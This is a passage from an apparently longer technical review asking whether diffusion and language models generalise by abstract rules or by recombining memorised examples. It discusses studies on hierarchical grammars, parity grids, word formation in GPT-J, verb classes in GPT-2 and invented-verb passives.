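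## Can diffusion models learn rules that span a whole image or sequence?

Some rules link distant parts of an image. For example, trousers should have two legs, and a sudoku grid must not repeat a digit in any row or column. These rules are hard for a model that works with small patches, because every patch can look right while the whole image breaks the rule. Suppose an image of 6 × 6 cells must contain an even number of black cells. Any arrangement of 35 cells can satisfy this rule if the last cell has the right colour. A local score machine, which processes only one small patch at a time, could therefore do no better than chance at following the rule.

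Nobody can list all the rules that photographs obey, so researchers train models on artificial data with known rules. They can then check separately whether each output obeys the rules and whether it copies a training example.

### A small grammar with billions of legal strings

The Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a family of small artificial grammars. To produce a string, a program picks one of v symbols at the top level and rewrites it as s symbols of the level below. It repeats this for each new symbol until, after L levels, it reaches the letters of the string. Every symbol has m possible rewrites, all equally likely, which the program draws at random when it creates the grammar and then keeps fixed. No two symbols share a rewrite, so anyone who knows the grammar can work backwards from the letters to the symbols that produced them.

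A grammar with L = 4 levels, v = 6 symbols per level, m = 4 rewrites per symbol and s = 2 children per rewrite produces strings of 2⁴ = 16 letters, because the number of symbols doubles at each level. Generating a string takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 rewrites, each with four options, so there are 6 × 4¹⁵, or about 6.4 billion, legal strings. Six letters can form about 2.8 trillion 16-letter strings, so only about one in 440 is legal.

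At each level, 24 of the 36 possible pairs are legal, because each of the six symbols has four rewrites. A string can consist entirely of legal letter pairs and still be illegal, because the eight symbols that were rewritten into those pairs must also form legal pairs, as must the four symbols one level up and the two above them.

### Learning the grammar level by level

In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025), Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from such grammars. The noise replaced letters with random ones, and the network learned to estimate the original letters. The main grammar had five levels, 16 symbols per level and three rewrites per symbol. The networks were large enough to memorise their training data, so the researchers ended training when the loss on new strings stopped improving. For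 each training set size, they generated 1,024 strings with the trained model and measured how many obeyed the rules at each level.

The networks learned the lowest level first and needed more data for each level above it. Favero and colleagues explain this order by noting that the choice of how to rewrite a symbol affects only the block of letters it produces. If the symbol K can become ab, dc, ea or ff, then all four pairs occur next to the same letters equally often. A network can therefore group the pairs by comparing their contexts, much as word2vec, an older method for representing words, uses each word's neighbours. Once it represents all four pairs as K, it can compare the contexts of pairs of symbols in the same way, and so on up to the top level.

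The amount of data this takes depends on how strong the statistical link is between a letter and a group of symbols in a neighbouring block. Let f = m/vˢ⁻¹ be the fraction of possible groups that are legal. For the rules at level ℓ, counted from the bottom, the typical strength of the link is

√[ (1 − f) / (v³ mℓ⁺²) ]

Each extra level weakens it by a factor of √m, because another random choice among m rewrites separates the letter from the distant block. With P training strings, chance fluctuations have a size of about 1/√(v²mP). The network can detect the link once it exceeds these fluctuations. Setting the two equal gives

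P_ℓ = v · mℓ⁺¹ / (1 − f)

for level 2 and above, where ℓ + 1 is the exponent of m. The lowest level needs only about v · m strings, since the network just has to learn which groups of letters are legal.

The table applies the formula to the four-level grammar, where f is 2/3. The last column gives the share of a model's strings that are legal when it has learned the rules up to that level and chooses everything above it at random.

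| Highest level learned | Training strings needed | Blocks that are always legal | Whole strings that are legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 24 | 2 letters | 6% |
| 2 | 1,152 | 4 letters | 30% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 8 letters | 67% |
| 4 | 18,432 | 16 letters | 100% |

These numbers are rough, because the derivation is exact only for large v and m. A model trained on 5,000 strings should produce strings whose halves are each legal but often do not belong together. Learning the full grammar requires an estimated 18,432 strings, about three in every million legal ones. Adding a fifth level would double the length of the strings and quadruple the data needed, while the number of legal strings would rise to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

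Favero and colleagues checked the formula in several ways. In the five-level grammar, the training set size at which each level improved grew roughly as predicted. They also varied m in a two-level grammar and found that the amount of data needed to get half of the strings right grew as m³, again as predicted. A simple clustering program that grouped blocks by their average context needed similar amounts of data.

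Favero and colleagues also replaced parts of an input with other rewrites of the same symbols and measured how much the network's activations changed. As the training set grew, the deeper layers of the network's first half became insensitive to these replacements, one level after another. The network began to obey the rules at each level when it became insensitive to replacements one level below. This timing supports the proposed mechanism, but the researchers did not alter the activations to test whether the network uses them.

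Models of real text and images also became coherent over longer distances during training. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion language model with about 165 million parameters on web text. After 10⁸ tokens it produced strings of unrelated words, and after 10⁹ its phrases made some sense but its sentences did not. After 10¹⁰ tokens it wrote long grammatical sentences that still wandered, one of them ending "because it was my game against Juventus". An image model trained on ImageNet matched the simple features of real photographs early and their more abstract features later. Both results fit the theory, but they are not specific evidence of grouping by context, because coherence would also spread if a model learned to use distant context in some other way.

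### From stored pairs to categories

Grouping by context is one way a network can get from stored fragments to abstract categories, at least for this kind of grammar. At the lowest level, the network has to learn the 24 legal letter pairs one by one because, as Favero and colleagues write, they have no internal structure and "can only be memorized". At the next level, it also has to learn 24 pairs, but these are pairs of categories. Each category has four rewrites, so the 24 pairs cover 24 × 4 × 4 = 384 blocks of four letters.

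The four-level grammar has 98,304 legal half-strings, and 18,432 training strings contain at most 36,864 of them. A model that could only reuse half-strings from training could not produce the rest, but one that has learned all four levels can, because a rule about K applies to every rewrite of K. To that extent, a model that has learned all four levels fits the abstract-structure account.

The network still has to learn case by case which fragments belong to which category. If K had a fifth rewrite, the network could not use it in place of the others until that rewrite had appeared in enough contexts during training. Chang and colleagues' two-hop networks had the same limitation. Those networks grouped fragments that gave identical outputs, while here the fragments only have to appear in statistically similar contexts.

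The categories are also less general than the word "grammar" suggests. Each level has its own symbols and rewrites, so the network learns no rule that it could reapply to its own output to make longer strings. Favero and colleagues drew their training strings at random from all the legal ones and did not systematically withhold any combination. A stricter test would remove every training string in which ab stands next to a particular block, keep those in which dc, ea or ff stands next to it, and check whether the model still produces ab next to that block.

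### Parity, counting and the two clocks

A network can discover the grammar's structure in small steps, but other rules have no structure that can be learned this way. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion transformers on 6 × 6 grids that obeyed one of several rules. In their main task, the 36 black or white cells form groups of G cells, and a parity rule requires every group to contain an even number of black ones. Given all but one of the cells in a group, a network can work out the last one, but given fewer, it can't infer anything about the rest.

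Wang and colleagues recorded two points in training. The rule clock is the first step at which more than 90% of the generated grids obey the rule in every group. The memorisation clock is the first step at which more than 10% are exact copies of training grids. If the rule clock comes first, most outputs between the two steps are both new and correct, and they call this interval the innovation window.

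Most of the networks in the table had six layers and 4,096 training grids.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Parity, groups of 2 | Learned after about 1,000 steps |
| Parity, groups of 3 | Learned after about 10,000 steps |
| Parity, groups of 4 | Learned after about 100,000 steps |
| Parity, groups of 6 | Learned in some runs only |
| Parity, groups of 9 or more | Not learned in a million steps, even with 12 layers |
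| Exactly K black cells in the grid | Learned after about 1,000 steps for every K tested |
| Exactly K black cells in each row | Learned at least as quickly |
| Six symbols, each once per row | Learned after about 1,000 steps |
| Latin square (each symbol once per row and column) | Learned later and less accurately, with columns lagging behind rows |
| Sudoku (also once per 2 × 3 block) | Learned later than the row rule |

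The time before memorisation begins depends mainly on the number of training grids, N, and hardly on the rule. The six-layer network starts copying training grids after about 35 · N¹·¹⁴ steps, which is roughly 460,000 steps for 4,096 grids. For groups of three, the network produces correct new grids for a long period before then. There are about 16.8 million valid grids of this kind, far more than the training set contains.

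More training data delays memorisation but barely changes how long the easy rules take to learn. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) likewise describes training as a competition between time scales, in which a larger training set leaves more time to generate coherent new data. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 grids memorised them before learning parity in groups of six, while networks trained on 4,096 to 16,384 grids learned the rule. Repeated runs weaken this result, because networks learned the rule in two of three runs with 4,096 grids but in only one of three with 65,536.

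Transformers that generate the cells one at a time, as a language model generates words, also learned the rules and memorised the training data on separate timescales. They learned the easier parity rules faster than the diffusion models did, but they also memorised much sooner, so their innovation windows were shorter.

The counting rules show that distance alone does not make a rule hard. "Exactly 18 black cells" involves the whole grid, yet the networks learned it as quickly as parity in pairs. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the calculation each rule requires. If black is +1 and white is −1, a grid with K black cells must sum to 2K − 36. To correct a grid, the network needs only one total, which every cell can use. For parity, the correction to each cell depends on the product of all the other cells in its group. Networks are known to have difficulty learning products of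 many terms, because no smaller set of the terms gives a partial answer.

Counting cells is also easier than counting objects because the network does not have to determine where each cell goes. The cells have fixed positions, like the objects in Jeong and colleagues' sector layout.

### New grids from familiar groups

During the innovation window, the networks have learned something that extends beyond whole training examples. For groups of three, Wang and colleagues added noise to training grids, to valid grids outside the training set and to random grids. After the rule clock, the network removed noise from both kinds of valid grid equally well, and better than from random ones. It began to do better on the training grids only around the memorisation clock, and then increasingly pulled nearby valid grids towards them.

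The network could still be recombining memorised groups, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. At the end of training, most of the valid groups their networks produced, for sizes up to 12, also occurred in the training data. They call this "combinatorial creativity", meaning combining familiar groups into new grids.

But the training data contain nearly every valid group of these sizes. There are only four valid groups of three cells and 2,048 valid groups of twelve. The 4,096 training grids each contain three groups of twelve, and these 12,288 groups cover more than 99% of the possibilities. A network that had learned the parity rule perfectly would therefore also produce almost only groups that appear in the training data. Only larger groups can distinguish the two explanations. With groups of 18, the training data cover about 6% of the valid ones, so a network that followed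 the rule would produce mostly new groups. The networks did not learn the rule for groups of 18, so this test cannot distinguish the explanations.

The failure with groups of nine is hard to explain with a simple version of either account. A general parity rule should work for nine cells as it does for three. There are also only 256 valid groups of nine, and each appears about 16 times in every position in the training data, so a network that easily stored groups as fragments could have learned them all well before it memorised whole grids. Both the rule and the list of valid groups seem hard for these networks to learn when no part of a group helps predict the rest.

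### Rules that models learn only roughly

A parity rule is either obeyed or broken, but a model can follow a geometric rule approximately. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained diffusion models on simple drawings of a sun, a pole and its shadow. In every training image, the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, and a straight line runs from the sun past the top of the pole to the tip of the shadow. If the sun is a distance l₁ to the side of the pole and h₁ above its top, a pole of height h₂ must have a shadow of length

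l₂ = l₁h₂ / h₁

About 30% of the 2,000 generated images lacked a recognisable sun, pole or shadow. Among the rest, only one had the sun and shadow on the same side. For the length rule, however, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned the rough proportion but not the precise formula. The measuring program recovered the formula almost perfectly from the training images, so measurement error does not explain why the generated images deviate from it.

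Han and colleagues found the same pattern in three other tasks. In one, an image contains two touching circles, and one radius must be √2 times the other. The models always made the circles different sizes but did not keep the exact ratio. Larger training sets, higher resolution and transformer architectures did not change the overall conclusion. Han and colleagues also proved, for a simplified kind of data and a two-layer network, that training with the usual objective cannot reduce the error on this type of rule below a certain minimum.

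The success with the simpler rules is weak evidence that the models had learned rules. As Han and colleagues point out, no training image had the sun and shadow on the same side, so a model could break that rule only by inventing a new arrangement. A model that relies on similarity to stored examples should also produce the rough proportion, since it would give a sun between two familiar positions a shadow between the two familiar lengths. The models may instead have learned the exact formula but applied it imprecisely. In that case, their errors should mainly be scattered around the correct lengths, but the average trend in the generated images also departed from the formula.

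Wang and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky trained diffusion models on RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, with the panels encoded as arrays of whole numbers. The models learned only some of the rules behind the puzzles. They had difficulty with logical operations on sets of attributes, especially "exclusive or", under which a panel contains whatever appears in exactly one of two others. This is a parity rule, since each attribute must appear in an even number of the three panels. But it links only three panels for any one attribute, and groups of three were easy in the grid experiments, so the number of interacting parts cannot fully explain the difficulty.

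### Copies and new outputs from the same model

Rule-following and copying overlap during training, so a model doesn't simply switch from one to the other. Wang and colleagues repeatedly generated grids from the same starting noise late in training. The same noise could produce a new valid grid at one step, a training grid at a later step and a new one again after that.

Copying can also affect parts of an output before it affects the whole. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) studied this with the four-level grammar described above and 20,000 different training strings. They made some rewrites more common than others at one level of the grammar. The networks first learned to produce new legal strings and later began to copy training strings. They copied strings made of common rewrites earlier on average,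 although every string occurred only once in training. This preference disappeared when the unequal rewrites were at the top level.

To detect partial copying, they checked how many of the generated half-strings also occurred in the training data. Some would do so by chance, so they calculated

λ = (c − f) / (1 − f)

where c is the share of generated halves that occur in training and f is now the share of all legal halves that do. Both shares refer to halves built from the same symbol and rewrite. If f is 20% and c is 36%, λ is 0.2, as if the model copied a fifth of its halves and chose the rest fairly. The measure counts any excess of training halves as copying, even if the excess has another cause.

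λ rose before the networks produced a detectable number of complete copies. In the smallest network, complete copies stayed at or below about 10% even after 100,000 passes through the data, but λ still showed partial memorisation. A string can therefore be new as a whole and obey every rule of the grammar while containing a half that the network has memorised. A test that looks only for complete copies would count it as fully new.

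Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar order in a model trained on 10,000 celebrity faces, which reproduced faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than those with unusual combinations. By the end of the run, about 29% of its images were copies by their criterion.

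## Do language models form new words and phrases by rule or from stored examples?

A text from a language model, like an image from a diffusion model, can be new as a whole and still contain copied parts. Researchers can measure how much of a text is copied, but not how the model produced the rest from that measurement alone. Experiments with invented words are more informative, because applying a general rule and drawing on stored examples can lead to different results for the same word.

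### Copied and new word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the model's training data. An eight-word sentence has four 5-grams, so if three occur in the training data, its 5-gram novelty is 25%. McCoy and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 as part of RAVEN, a set of analyses unrelated to the visual puzzles of the same name.

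Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, applied the measure to OLMo and Pythia, two families of language models with public training data. They used n-grams of four to six words because nearly all shorter sequences occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones do not. The table compares OLMo-7B-Instruct, a version of OLMo trained to follow instructions, with the reference answers for two sets of tasks.

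| Text | New 4-grams | New 5-grams | New 6-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of poetry, model | 40% | 71% | 87% |
| Lines of poetry, reference | 19% | 36% | 46% |
| Practical problems, model | 30% | 56% | 78% |
| Practical problems, reference | 36% | 60% | 80% |

The model's text is much more novel than the reference text in one task and slightly less novel in the other. Novelty also rises when the model chooses improbable words more often, and a program that picked words at random would score close to 100%. When Padmakumar and colleagues changed a setting to make a base version of OLMo choose such words more often, its n-gram novelty kept rising, but the quality of its text eventually fell.

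In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages by people and by models, and scored each expression's novelty by how improbable its words were, given the n-grams in the training data. To count as creative, an expression had to be original and make sense both alone and in context. In about 91% of their judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers did not rate the expression as creative. In OLMo's passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, but the human passages showed no such effect.

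N-gram novelty also counts a close paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. Their definition of the novelty of an output y is

min over d of [ 1 − cos( φ(y), φ(d) ) ]

where d is any document in the training data and φ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. In practice, they retrieved the 100 closest training passages for each output, compared them with pieces of the output of 50 to 500 tokens, and divided the similarity by the typical value for human text the model had not trained on. A result of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the training data as human text is.

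Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two small model families with public training data. When continuing a human document, SmolLM scored around 1 and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Without a document to continue, both produced text closer to their training data. Both also drew on training data over much longer stretches than n-gram comparisons had suggested.

Neither measure can distinguish the mix-and-match account from the abstract-structure account. A model may produce a new sequence by joining two memorised phrases or by applying a grammatical rule. A repeated sequence also fits both accounts, since a model that built every sentence from scratch would still often write "I don't know what you mean". To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which the two accounts predict different outputs.

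### Nouns in -ity and -ness

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity or -ness. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity, as in "availability", and adjectives in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either. "Sensitive" usually becomes "sensitivity", but "manipulative" usually becomes "manipulativeness".

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, used this variation to test GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public. They point out that most earlier studies had looked at very regular parts of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, where a rule and an analogy with stored examples predict the same output.

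Hofmann and colleagues used a program to generate 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns, such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness", and took the more probable one as its choice. They repeated the comparison with 12 prompts, because the wording of a request can change a model's answer. Some prompts asked for a noun explicitly, and others were as short as "Noun:".

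They also trained two much simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile, one that learns rules and one that compares words with stored examples. If GPT-J's outputs for invented words match one model's more often than the other's, this is evidence that GPT-J works in a similar way to that model.

### How the two simpler models choose

The rule learner, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts from individual pairs of words. For instance, it can form the rule "add -ity after -tive" from "sensitive/sensitivity" and "creative/creativity". It keeps merging rules into more general ones and gives each a confidence value based on how often the rule is right and how many words support it. For a new adjective, it applies the matching rule with the highest confidence. Once it has selected a rule, the adjective's resemblance to particular known words makes no difference.

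The exemplar model, called the Generalized Context Model, forms no rules. It stores all the pairs and compares a new adjective w with every stored adjective j that has a noun of the relevant kind:

support for -ness = Σ nⱼ · similarity(w, j)

It calculates the support for -ity in the same way, using the adjectives whose nouns end in -ity, and chooses the ending with more support. Similarity depends only on the words' form, not their meaning.

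Both models come in two versions. In the type-based version, every noun counts once, so nⱼ is always 1. In the token-based version, nⱼ is the number of times the noun occurs in the Pile, so frequent nouns have more influence.

The models can disagree about which noun to form from the invented adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the rule learner choose "pepulativity" because the matching rule with the highest confidence adds -ity after -tive. The type-based exemplar model also chooses it, because known adjectives ending in -lative form 88 nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness.

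The token-based exemplar model chooses "pepulativeness". One of the closest known words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". In the type-based version, "manipulative" counts equally towards -ity and -ness, but in the token-based version it favours -ness by about 59 to 1. GPT-J also prefers "pepulativeness".

### Which model agrees with GPT-J?

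The table shows how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the 12 prompts.

| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The regular endings do not help distinguish rules from stored examples, because all four models always choose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J departed from this pattern in about 11% of its answers for -able, but in only two of 600 for -ish ("turgeishity" and "prienishity").

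For -ous, the token-based exemplar model agrees with GPT-J significantly more often than the other three models do. Its lead over the best rule learner is a little more than two words in 50. For -ive, it agrees with GPT-J significantly more often than both type-based models do. Its lead over the token-based rule learner is 0.026, or about one word in 50 for each prompt, which Hofmann and colleagues do not mark as significant.

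The exemplar model's advantage also depends on counting every occurrence of a noun. When each noun counts only once, the rule learner agrees with GPT-J more often than the exemplar model does, for both -ive and -ous. The result therefore favours one kind of analogy, in which common words have more influence, over one particular rule learner. Even that kind of analogy predicts only about 70% of GPT-J's choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

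Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule. The table alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a different rule learner might do better, for example one that used GPT-J's input word pieces rather than sounds. Hofmann and colleagues also rely on a second argument, about words that GPT-J had seen in training.

### Memory for individual words

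Some linguists have proposed that people apply rules to regular words and use memory and analogy only for irregular ones. A speaker who forms regular nouns by rule doesn't need to store them, so on this theory it shouldn't matter whether a regular noun is common or rare.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the prediction with ten adjective endings, using adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as

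log p(noun that occurs) − log p(noun that does not occur)

and compared nouns that occur up to ten times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident about the common nouns for every ending and every prompt, including regular endings such as -ish and -less. The relative increase was largest for the endings with the most variation. GPT-J's preferences for known words also followed the Pile closely. Across nearly 49,000 adjectives, it preferred the more frequent noun 89.5% of the time.

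These results are strong evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual nouns, even regular ones. They are weaker evidence about how it forms new nouns, because a system could store every word it has seen and still apply a rule to words it has not. Hofmann and colleagues mention this possibility at the start of the paper. In such a system, memory would raise the probability of common nouns, as it does in GPT-J. The larger relative increase for variable endings could also be partly due to how it is calculated. GPT-J's confidence is lower for rare nouns with these endings, so the same absolute gain is a larger percentage increase.

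Together, the two results give more support to the mix-and-match account. GPT-J stores individual nouns, and its choices on invented words are somewhat closer to those of a model that uses such a store. But this is an intermediate kind of exemplar account, in which the model reuses similarities between whole words rather than assembling exact fragments.

### Comparison with people and GPT-4

Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns. Eleven people judged each invented adjective, and the majority choice counted as the human answer.

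| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Exemplars, types | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.960 |
| -ish | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| -ive | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.632 | 0.440 |
| -ous | 0.560 | 0.640 | 0.503 | 0.400 |

The type-based exemplar model matched people best overall, while GPT-J and GPT-4 did worse on the variable endings. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the language models' sensitivity to word frequency. People seem to count how many different words follow a pattern, so a very common word has no more influence than a rare one.

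However, the human answers for the variable endings are a poor standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between the judges was 0.90 for -ish and 0.59 for -able, but only 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous. Many of these majority choices could therefore have gone the other way with different judges. The agreement values come from the supplement to the 2024 preprint, which has the same title and main figures as the paper published in *PNAS* in May 2025.

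The supplement also compares GPT-4 with the simpler models. The token-based exemplar model agreed with GPT-4 on 50% of the -ive adjectives, against 48% for the token-based rule learner. For -ous, the figures were 80% and 76%. These leads are one and two words out of 50, so they barely favour exemplars over rules. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so Hofmann and colleagues assumed the Pile was a good enough substitute. They also could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they prompted it to state a preference.

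Hofmann and colleagues also compared people and GPT-J on 2,835 rare English words. People rate a rare word such as "precancellation" as fairly familiar because they recognise its parts. GPT-J assigned no higher probability to words with recognisable parts than to other rare words. Hofmann and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-J doesn't break words down as people do. But a word's probability is an estimate of how often it occurs, so a model that understood the parts of "precancellation" should still predict that it is rare.

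### Verb classes during training

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, also found evidence of abstraction, in how GPT-2 small learns verbs. They studied whether the model learns general classes of verbs before or after it learns about individual verbs. If abstraction comes first, verbs of the same class should behave alike as soon as the model starts to treat verbs differently from one another. If stored examples come first, the model should learn a separate pattern for each verb, and the classes should emerge later.

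They used sentences that end just before a noun. "Toby accordingly goes to the" calls for a place, because "go" is a verb of motion. "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" calls for a recipient. For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many such sentences. They then compared each pair of verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(A, B) = ½ KL(A ‖ M) + ½ KL(B ‖ M), with M = (A + B) / 2

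Here A and B are the two verbs' averaged predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they become less similar. Jian and Manning calculated D at 450 points in training. Growing differences within a class mean that the model is learning about individual verbs. If the differences between classes are reliably larger than those within them, the model has learned something about the classes.

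The model never learned about individual verbs before it learned about verb classes. For 36 verbs of motion and 35 verbs of giving, the classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. In a second comparison, between verbs such as "meet" and verbs such as "spray", both changes began at the same time. The classes were furthest apart after 1,000 to 3,000 steps, but individual verbs continued to diverge until training ended at 400,000 steps.

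Jian and Manning found a similar pattern for verbs that require an object and for relative clauses. A noun should follow "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with" but not "The person that Optimus spoke with", because "the person" is already the object of "spoke with". GPT-2 learned this distinction for whole classes of verbs, but at different times, after a median of 950 training steps for verbs such as "speak" and 1,900 for verbs of giving. A model with a fully general rule for relative clauses would not need to learn it separately for each class, so this result fits the idea that GPT-2 learned a set of partly general templates.

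To check what a learner based on examples would do, Jian and Manning counted the words that occur near each verb in growing amounts of text. Unlike in GPT-2, the verbs in these counts diverged individually before they formed classes. However, the counts treat each verb separately, while the exemplar model in the noun experiment pools evidence from all similar words, which could make classes appear early. The comparison therefore rules out learning verb by verb, but not generalisation from similar examples.

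The sentences differ in more than the verb. Those with verbs of giving usually have an object before "to", such as "burritos", while those with verbs of motion usually do not. GPT-2 could use this difference to predict a person or a place before it has learned anything about the verbs.

### Arrangements of words as units

The second study of abstraction during training avoids such problems by using an artificial language. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network can learn facts about an arrangement of words that are not facts about the individual words. In English, for example, the word order in "Mary killed John" determines that Mary is the killer.

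In the artificial language, A and B are categories of 20 words each. They form two patterns, BAA and ABA. Words from a third category, M, appear in sentences with BAA, and words from a fourth, N, appear in sentences with ABA. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so a network that only counted which words occur together could not distinguish M from N. Other sentences contain M or N words without either pattern, to prevent the network from separating the categories using the fact that they never occur together.

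Wang and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in masked words. In the main network, the vectors for A and B words had separated after 4,000 steps, and those for M and N words after 39,200. They trained another network on a control language that had ABA in place of every BAA, so M and N words occurred with the same pattern. This network never separated M from N, even after 1.5 million steps. In tests on 100 networks, the models also learned to predict the right categories in sentences kept out of training.

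The networks began to learn each pattern's context as soon as they began to detect the pattern, but they generally learned the pattern sooner. Favero and colleagues' diffusion models likewise learned small groups of letters before larger ones.

The result shows that a network can represent an arrangement of categories independently of the words that fill it. The held-out sentences were too similar to the training sentences to show how far the network can generalize beyond them. The full dataset contained every possible combination of a BAA triple with an M word and of an ABA triple with an N word, and the network trained on about 90% of it. A learner could handle the rest by swapping words that appear in similar contexts.

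### A new verb in the passive

The studies of verbs and artificial patterns test categories whose members the model has seen many times. A harder test is whether a model can handle a new word in all the ways its category allows. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) tested this with an invented verb, "blorked". Someone who reads "It blorked that" learns almost nothing about what the verb means, but can still work out that "That was blorked by it" is probably grammatical.

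Wilson and Frank taught people and language models which nouns could be the subject and object of the made-up verb "blorked" in active sentences. People filled in blanks and received feedback, while the models received further training on the sentences. Both then had to place the nouns in passive sentences. For example, if snow can blork tomatoes, then tomatoes can be blorked by snow.

Three experiments varied how easily "blorked" could take on the meaning of a known verb:

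- White things acted on red things. No English verb is restricted in this way.
- Buildings acted on vehicles, as with "house" or "shelter".
- People acted on drinks, as with "drink" or "sip".

In the first experiment, people did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, and a statistical comparison favoured no difference over a difference by about 16 to 1. All the language models, including Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, did worse on passives. The same was true with buildings and vehicles. The models succeeded only when they could give "blorked" a meaning like that of an existing verb.

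A model with a general rule for passives should not need a familiar meaning. The failures would be expected if the models treated "blorked" by analogy with a known verb, much as GPT-J may treat "pepulative" by analogy with "manipulative". The further training could have contributed to the failures, since a model can fit the active sentences by learning to put white things early and red things late. But every experiment used the same kind of training, so the training method alone cannot explain why a familiar meaning helped. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

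### Do the results conflict?

Wilson and Frank found that language models depended on similar verbs when handling the passive, which is part of sentence grammar. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models form words by analogy and sentences by rule.

The findings are easier to reconcile if learning a category and adding a new word to it are different processes. Jian and Manning show that GPT-2 gives known verbs class-like behaviour early in training, but they do not test whether the model extends that behaviour to a verb it has barely seen. Two studies that test new words, by Hofmann and colleagues and by Wilson and Frank, find that similarity to known words matters. Chang and colleagues' two-hop networks also formed categories but needed shared contexts to add a new member.

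Jian and Manning describe two earlier studies that reached a similar compromise, that models encode abstractions through exemplars. A model could then have a real category of verbs without a rule that applies to every word labelled as a verb. Whether such categories work as variables inside the network is a separate question.

### How far does the noun result extend?

Hofmann and colleagues ran their full test on one model from 2021 and one pattern of English word formation, the choice between -ity and -ness. They chose this pattern because it varies, which makes it useful for separating rules from exemplars but unrepresentative of grammar as a whole. Earlier research had already explained people's choices between the two suffixes by analogy. A language model trained on people's writing would therefore be unlikely to learn a strict rule for words such as "cormasive", and its behaviour on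 such words is weak evidence of how it handles the regular parts of the language.

Some later accounts of the finding go further than the evidence. The University of Oxford's press release was headlined *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, although GPT-J was the main model tested, and both GPT-J and GPT-4 matched people less well than a simple exemplar model did. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) cites the preprint to support the broader claim that language models do not need algebraic rules to generalise in natural language. It also argues that people often depart from rules, so a model's failure on a rule-based test may be human-like. This is a fair objection to such tests, but evidence of analogy in one case does not show that rules are unnecessary elsewhere.

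No one seems to have published a replication on a newer large model with public training data. The nearest comparison is *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), which trained small networks with five transformer architectures on Spanish verbs. It tested them on a pattern in which certain forms of a verb share an irregular stem, as in "tengo" and "tenga". When 90% of the training verbs followed the pattern, the networks predicted 88–90% of its forms correctly. When only 10% did, all the networks were more accurate on verbs without the pattern. None generalised to invented verbs as people do. These results support the finding that frequency affects how networks inflect words, but they do not show whether the networks use rules or stored examples, because a rule learner's confidence also depends on how many words follow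 each rule.

Jian and Manning say that their study leaves open the case of the suffix -ness. Researchers could repeat the noun experiment at many points in the training of a model whose training data is public. If the model began to prefer -ness for all adjectives ending in -ish before it learned particular nouns such as "selfishness", that would be evidence of early abstraction in the same part of language where Hofmann and colleagues found analogy.

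## Do language models compute the intermediate steps of a composed task?

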